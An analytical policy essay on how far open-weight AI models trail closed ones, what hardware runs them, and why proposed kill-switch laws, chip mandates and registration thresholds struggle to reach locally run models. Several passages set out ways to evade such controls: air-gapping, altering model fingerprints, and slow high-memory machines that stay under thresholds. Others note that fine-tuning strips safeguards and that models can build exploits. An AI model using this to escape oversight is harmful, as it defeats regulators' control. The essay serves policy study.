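In June 2026 the US government could force Anthropic's Fable 5 offline because the model ran only on servers its provider controlled. By November, anyone with a suitable machine could download a model that scored higher than Fable 5 on one general index and run it without a provider. The government has trouble applying most of its existing powers to the owner of that machine.

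### How far open-weight models trail

The downloadable model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI published on November 4. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) places it on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which scores models of different ages on one scale. On December 3 the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Kimi had the highest score of any open-weight model, 337, and a closed model had first reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323, a level Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier.

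These lags grow daily until someone publishes better weights. Kimi's was only 64 days when its weights were published. Raschka adds that AI companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the true gap is probably wider. The gap also depends on the index used. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that on a different Artificial Analysis index in October, Kimi scored 55 and trailed only Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 58. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average lag of four months in the first part of 2026.

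The gap is wider for hacking, the ability that led to the June order. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives the best open-weight score to GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. If the six-to-seven-month lag holds, an open-weight model should match the hacking ability of June's best closed models around the turn of the year. GLM-5.3 is already good enough to help attackers. Firefox's developers publish security fixes before users receive them. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working one-click exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

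### What hardware runs them

A model's weights have to fit in memory. The memory they need is roughly the number of parameters (the individual numbers in the weights) times the bytes each one takes up. Developers often store a parameter in 16 bits, or 2 bytes. Quantisation, which rounds the parameters, can reduce that to 4 bits, or half a byte, with some loss of quality. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, so its weights need about 5.6 terabytes (TB) at 16 bits and 1.4 TB at 4 bits.

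| Model | Parameters | At 16 bits | At 4 bits | A machine that can hold it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 5.6 TB | 1.4 TB | Server with eight B300 data-centre GPUs, at 4 bits |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 284 billion | 568 GB | 142 GB | Laptop with 128 GB, if compressed below 4 bits |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 27 billion | 54 GB | 13.5 GB | Gaming GPU with 32 GB, at 4 bits |

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so the two should need about the same hardware. K3's files total about 1.56 TB, slightly more than 4 bits per parameter would take, because the 4-bit format adds a scaling factor for each group of parameters and some parts of the model stay at 16 bits. K3 uses only 104 billion of its parameters for each token (a word or part of a word). This reduces the amount of arithmetic but not the memory needed, since the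 next token may need different parameters.

Moonshot AI's specification page for its Kimi K3 model lists a Dell server with B300 GPUs as compatible. Eight B300s have about 2.3 TB of memory, enough to hold the model's weights and the text it is working on. A server like that costs several hundred thousand dollars. Northflank, a company that sells hosting, reports that Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators for commercial service. On gaming GPUs with 32 GB each, holding the weights alone would take 49 cards.

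Ordinary buyers can run smaller models on their own computers. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* describes a version of DeepSeek V4 Flash that fits in 80.8 GB, or about 2.3 bits per parameter. The benchmark score it reports is for the uncompressed model, so the laptop version may perform worse. In August, Qwen 3.8 27B scored within one point of GLM-5.2, a model with 28 times as many parameters, according to Willison (2026) in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. A speaker at an AI Engineer (2026) conference predicted that a model running on a 32 GB GPU would match GLM-5.2 within about 18 months and called the estimate conservative. By that index, the prediction had nearly come true by August.

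The best general estimate of the lag for home users is still Epoch AI's, from August 2025. Epoch AI found that a single top gaming GPU, costing under $2,500, could run models that matched the best available 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the lag in real use may be somewhat longer, because small models are more likely to be tuned to particular benchmarks. If the lag is 6 to 12 months, a model as capable as Fable 5 should first run on a gaming GPU between December 2026 and June 2027, and one as capable as Fable 5.2 by about November 2027.

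### Why the AI Kill Switch Act misses local users

The proposed AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) would regulate companies rather than copies of a model. A shutdown order could go only to a "covered entity", meaning a company that operates the model, offers it to others "through a programmatic interface, hosted service, or other similar mechanism", and meets the $500 million revenue threshold.

Running Kimi K3.1 Pro on one's own server meets at most the first of these conditions. The model may well have cost enough to develop to count as covered technology, but no covered entity operates that copy.

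A separate exemption protects anyone who operates a model, or offers it to others, "for personal, academic, or non-commercial utilization only". When updating the definitions each year, the secretary of homeland security would have to consider how developers make their weights available. A later rule could therefore cover small hosting firms, or perhaps companies that publish weights. It could not remove the exemption, because the rulemaking power is expressly subject to it.

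Some users are neither exempt from the Act nor covered by it. An architecture firm that runs a model on its own server for client work is not exempt, because that use is commercial. But the firm does not offer the model to anyone else, so the Act does not cover it unless the secretary changes the definition.

The Act is less clear about a large company that hosts a model and also publishes its weights. The company can turn off its own service but not the copies that other people have downloaded. The company's duty to be able to "shut down such technology" probably covers only its own service, since the same list begins by referring to the technology "of such covered entity". If a court read the duty to include every copy, a covered company could comply only by never publishing weights, and Congress would have imposed a major ban only by implication.

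The gap may be deliberate. The bill gives officials no way to shut down a household's computer themselves, so a shutdown order would amount to asking the owner to switch it off.

### Three owners under six mechanisms

Suppose three American owners bought their GPUs before any chip mandate existed. A household runs a compressed Qwen model on its one gaming GPU. A university has 64 data-centre GPUs that many research groups share. A small cloud firm bought 256 data-centre GPUs on credit and rents them to customers, some of whom run Kimi K3.1 Pro. The two kinds of mandate in the table are hypothetical, and the shutdown order comes from H.R. 9917, which is still a bill.

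| Mechanism | Household workstation | University cluster | Small cloud firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point-of-sale mandate | Does not apply to the current GPU; applies to the next one only if the law covers gaming cards | Applies as the university replaces its GPUs | Applies to new GPUs, so coverage grows as the firm expands |
| Lender's right | None if the household paid cash; doubtful even if it borrowed | Only if the university borrowed; lender could disable or repossess after a default | Applies after a default; lender could repossess, but its right to disable rented-out GPUs is unclear |
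| Export condition | None unless the GPU goes abroad | None for work on campus | None at home; can restrict location and customers at a foreign site |
| Shutdown order | Exempt | Exempt if all use is academic or non-commercial; below the revenue threshold anyway | Below the threshold; a later rule could require the firm to cut off a model or customer |
| Warrant | Applies with probable cause of a crime; agents can seize the machine | Same, but seizing the cluster would stop unrelated research | Same; agents could seize data or servers, and the firm could close the customer's account |
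| Retroactive mandate | Could apply, but officials would struggle to find the GPU or check it | Could apply; inspectors could visit a known site | Could apply; inspectors could check machines and customer records |

Of these mechanisms, only a warrant can currently reach a model on all three owners' machines, and getting one requires evidence of a crime. A warrant works best against the household, where one seizure would shut everything down. At the university, agents would have good reason to take one user's files and leave the hardware running.

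The cloud firm would be the easiest to regulate, even though H.R. 9917 leaves it out. It knows who its customers are and can suspend their access without altering a chip. Few households can afford the server that Kimi needs, so many people who run the strongest open-weight models will presumably rent GPUs from such firms. If Congress wanted the Act to cover more open-weight models, lowering the revenue threshold for hosting firms would probably do more than removing the personal exemption. A lower threshold would also burden firms that are much less able to pay for compliance.

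Congress could also make safeguards on large clusters a condition of federal research grants to universities, an option the table leaves out. A university that refused would lose the funding but could leave its machines unchanged.

### Old chips, offline machines and unidentified models

A point-of-sale mandate would take years to affect most owners. Ansari cites a timetable in which controls would become common between mid-2032 and the start of 2035 if chip firms began work in January 2027. If home users still trailed the best closed models by a year or less, they could by then be running models as capable as the best closed models of 2031 or later. Some would still be using chips sold before the mandate, if those chips had enough memory.

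Keeping a machine offline prevents most forms of remote control. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points out that the government can run OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models on air-gapped (fully disconnected) computers without having a relationship with OpenAI or negotiating a usage policy. Private owners can also run the models this way.

A law could treat going offline as a violation in itself. The drone identification rule does something similar by requiring pilots to land if the broadcast fails. But hospitals, defence contractors and careful businesses isolate computers for good reasons, so the law would need exceptions, which other owners could then claim.

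Making hardware recognise a prohibited model is even harder. Ansari describes classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures, using signals such as power consumption and network traffic. The tests took place in cloud environments where users cooperated, and nobody has systematically tested the method against users who disguise their work. A classifier that can tell training from a climate simulation also may not be able to tell one finished model from another. Ansari notes that the H100 already has counters for arithmetic operations, memory use and power, but these measure how much work a chip does and can't show whose model it is running.

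Software on the machine could compare the digital fingerprints of a model's files with those on a list of banned models. But an owner can change a model's fingerprint by altering a single parameter, and compressing the model changes nearly all of its parameters.

Limiting the quantity of computation has a different weakness, because a limit strict enough to stop someone from running a model would also make a gaming GPU useless for games. A model that uses all 27 billion of its parameters for every token needs about 54 billion operations per token, one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. A top gaming GPU can perform roughly 200 trillion operations a second. If a throttle cut its arithmetic to 1% of that, the GPU could still in principle produce about 37 tokens a second, several times faster than most people read. To stop someone from running the model, the throttle would have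 to slow the memory too or cut the arithmetic much further.

Authorities enforcing a law against running a particular model at home would therefore have to rely mainly on evidence about the owner, such as download records, a tip-off or the harm the model had done.

### NVIDIA's mining limiter and data-centre ban

NVIDIA has tried twice to restrict what buyers do with gaming GPUs, once with a technical limit and once with a contract. In February 2021, when cryptocurrency miners were buying up gaming cards, it launched the RTX 3060 with a limiter that detected Ethereum's mining algorithm and cut mining speed by about half without affecting games. NVIDIA said that a secure handshake between the driver, the chip and the firmware would prevent anyone from removing the limiter.

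Within weeks, NVIDIA accidentally released a test driver that turned the limiter off. The company added the limiter to new versions of other cards in May. By August, mining software could recover about 70% of full speed, and in May 2022 the mining company NiceHash announced software that restored full speed on most of the affected cards. The limiter lost its purpose that September, when Ethereum stopped using mining, and NVIDIA later removed it in a driver update.

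NVIDIA's mining limiter had advantages that an AI safeguard would lack. It had to recognise only one well-known algorithm, whereas developers constantly release new AI models, and NVIDIA controlled all the parts that enforced it. Even so, someone defeated it on most cards after only about 15 months. Many AI users would not have the miners' strong financial motive to bypass a safeguard, but once one capable person publishes a bypass, everyone else can use it.

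The limiter's failure is evidence against controls that try to detect a forbidden use. It is weaker evidence against an offline licence, which can stop a chip without detecting what the chip is running. The limiter did avoid the problem that ended the seat-belt interlock, because it barely affected people who bought the cards for games.

The contractual ban has lasted longer. Since late 2017, NVIDIA's driver licence for GeForce gaming cards has barred their use in data centres, except for blockchain processing. NVIDIA said at the time that it did not intend to stop non-commercial or research uses below data-centre scale. It had a commercial reason for the ban, because it sells more expensive GPUs for data centres.

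No technical limit enforces the licence term, and several small rental companies openly rent out gaming GPUs despite it. A large cloud company that depends on NVIDIA for supply has more reason to comply. The term does not affect home users, because it covers only data centres. A private company imposed both restrictions, so they are evidence of how well such limits work in practice, but not of whether a government could impose them.

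### Regulating data-centre chips only

If officials can rarely control a model on a home computer, legislators must decide which machines or people to regulate instead. The narrowest approach would cover only data-centre chips, as the Chip Security Act would for exports. *The Open-Weight Paradox* argues for regulating hardware rather than weights. It compares weights to encryption software, which spreads instantly, and chips to uranium centrifuges, which inspectors can physically examine. It recommends starting with voluntary pilot programmes on new chips, combined with public audits.

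This approach would not cover gaming GPUs, just as they become able to run more capable models. It could also push some AI work onto them, much as music copying moved from digital recorders to computers. Supporters can reply that scale still matters, because one gaming GPU could not run the hundreds of agents that attacked Hugging Face in July.

The reply is convincing for large cyberattacks and for training new models, which both need a lot of hardware, but much less so for instructions for making a weapon, because a person seeking them may need only one good answer.

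### Duties on those who release weights

A law could instead regulate developers before they publish a model's weights. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) argues that precautions before release matter more because nobody can recall the weights afterwards. A developer might have to test a model for dangerous abilities, remove risky training material or delay publication. *The Open-Weight Paradox* opposes closing access to weights but would make commercial distributors proportionately liable for foreseeable harm. This proposal draws on the European Union's revised product liability law, which covers software.

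Developers already take some of these steps voluntarily. According to The Next Web, Moonshot removed cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, which reduced its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor scored 33%, so the precaution offset only a small part of the improvement. Users can also undo some precautions. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) explains that anyone with the weights can fine-tune a model extensively, which means training it further for their own purposes.

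The best open-weight models are Chinese, which is an even bigger problem for an American law. If the law stopped every American release, Kimi would still be available. Even if it somehow kept Kimi out of the country and allowed Ergo, Americans would be set back only about three months by Raschka's measure.

A law could still have a practical effect by covering American websites that distribute weights and American firms that host models. Most people would probably not search foreign sites for a banned file, although determined criminals would. Publishing weights may count as speech, so a duty to test a model would be easier to defend in court than a ban on releasing it. This is the only one of the four approaches that could affect a model before it reaches a household, but it depends heavily on cooperation from China.

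### Registering clusters above a threshold

Some treaty proposals would exempt small owners and require everyone else to register. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, drafted an agreement that would have countries monitor any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 GPUs. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who are also at MIRI, suggested a limit of eight of the most advanced GPUs of 2024 in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

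Under the 16-GPU threshold, the university and the cloud firm would have to register, but the household would not. Measured by arithmetic speed, it would take about 76 top gaming GPUs to reach the limit. A server with eight B300s is equivalent to roughly 18 H100s, slightly over the limit, so the threshold happens to cover the standard machine for running Kimi.

An owner could avoid registration by using slower machines with plenty of memory. Sixteen of NVIDIA's DGX Spark desktop computers have about 2 TB of memory between them, enough to hold Kimi K3's files, but only about as much computing power as two H100s. They could run the model, but slowly. A threshold meant to cover people who run models would therefore have to count memory as well as computing power.

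The proposals mainly cover training, and their supporters could reply that this is enough, because people at home can run only models that someone else has trained. If a treaty stopped developers from training more dangerous models, home users would never get them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a control that also treats training differently from running models. It would limit the data flowing in and out of a group of, say, 128 chips, so that they could still run models for users but could not efficiently join a large training run elsewhere.

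A more serious weakness, according to the same report, is that several sites with small or medium numbers of chips could train a model together. The report gives a site with 5,000 chips as an example and concludes that governments may need to monitor even relatively small data centres. A threshold of 16 chips deals with much of this problem, but it means registering many laboratories and businesses that pose little risk, and it does nothing about dangerous models that people have already downloaded.

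### Leaving devices alone

NVIDIA opposes kill switches in GPUs, and supporters of right-to-compute laws want to make most restrictions on computers hard to justify. In their view, the government should punish people who use AI to commit crimes and should help potential victims defend themselves. This would avoid mistaken shutdowns, leave no switch for hackers to take over, and spare the government from paying owners for disabled hardware.

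Punishment comes too late for the victims, however, and may not deter an attacker in another country. If a model can turn a published security fix into a working attack for about $1,000, many more people can afford to try. A defender can answer that in the same example, Firefox's developers could shorten the time between publishing a repair and delivering it to users. That would protect people from attackers anywhere, including those whose computers no American law could reach.

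The argument is weaker for biological weapons, because human bodies can't be patched the way software can. In August 2025, OpenAI tested its open-weight gpt-oss-120b on practical knowledge relevant to biological threats. The model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*. The best models on the test came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. No chip mandate can recall gpt-oss-120b now. Governments can still require companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their orders, a safeguard that works wherever the customer's model runs.
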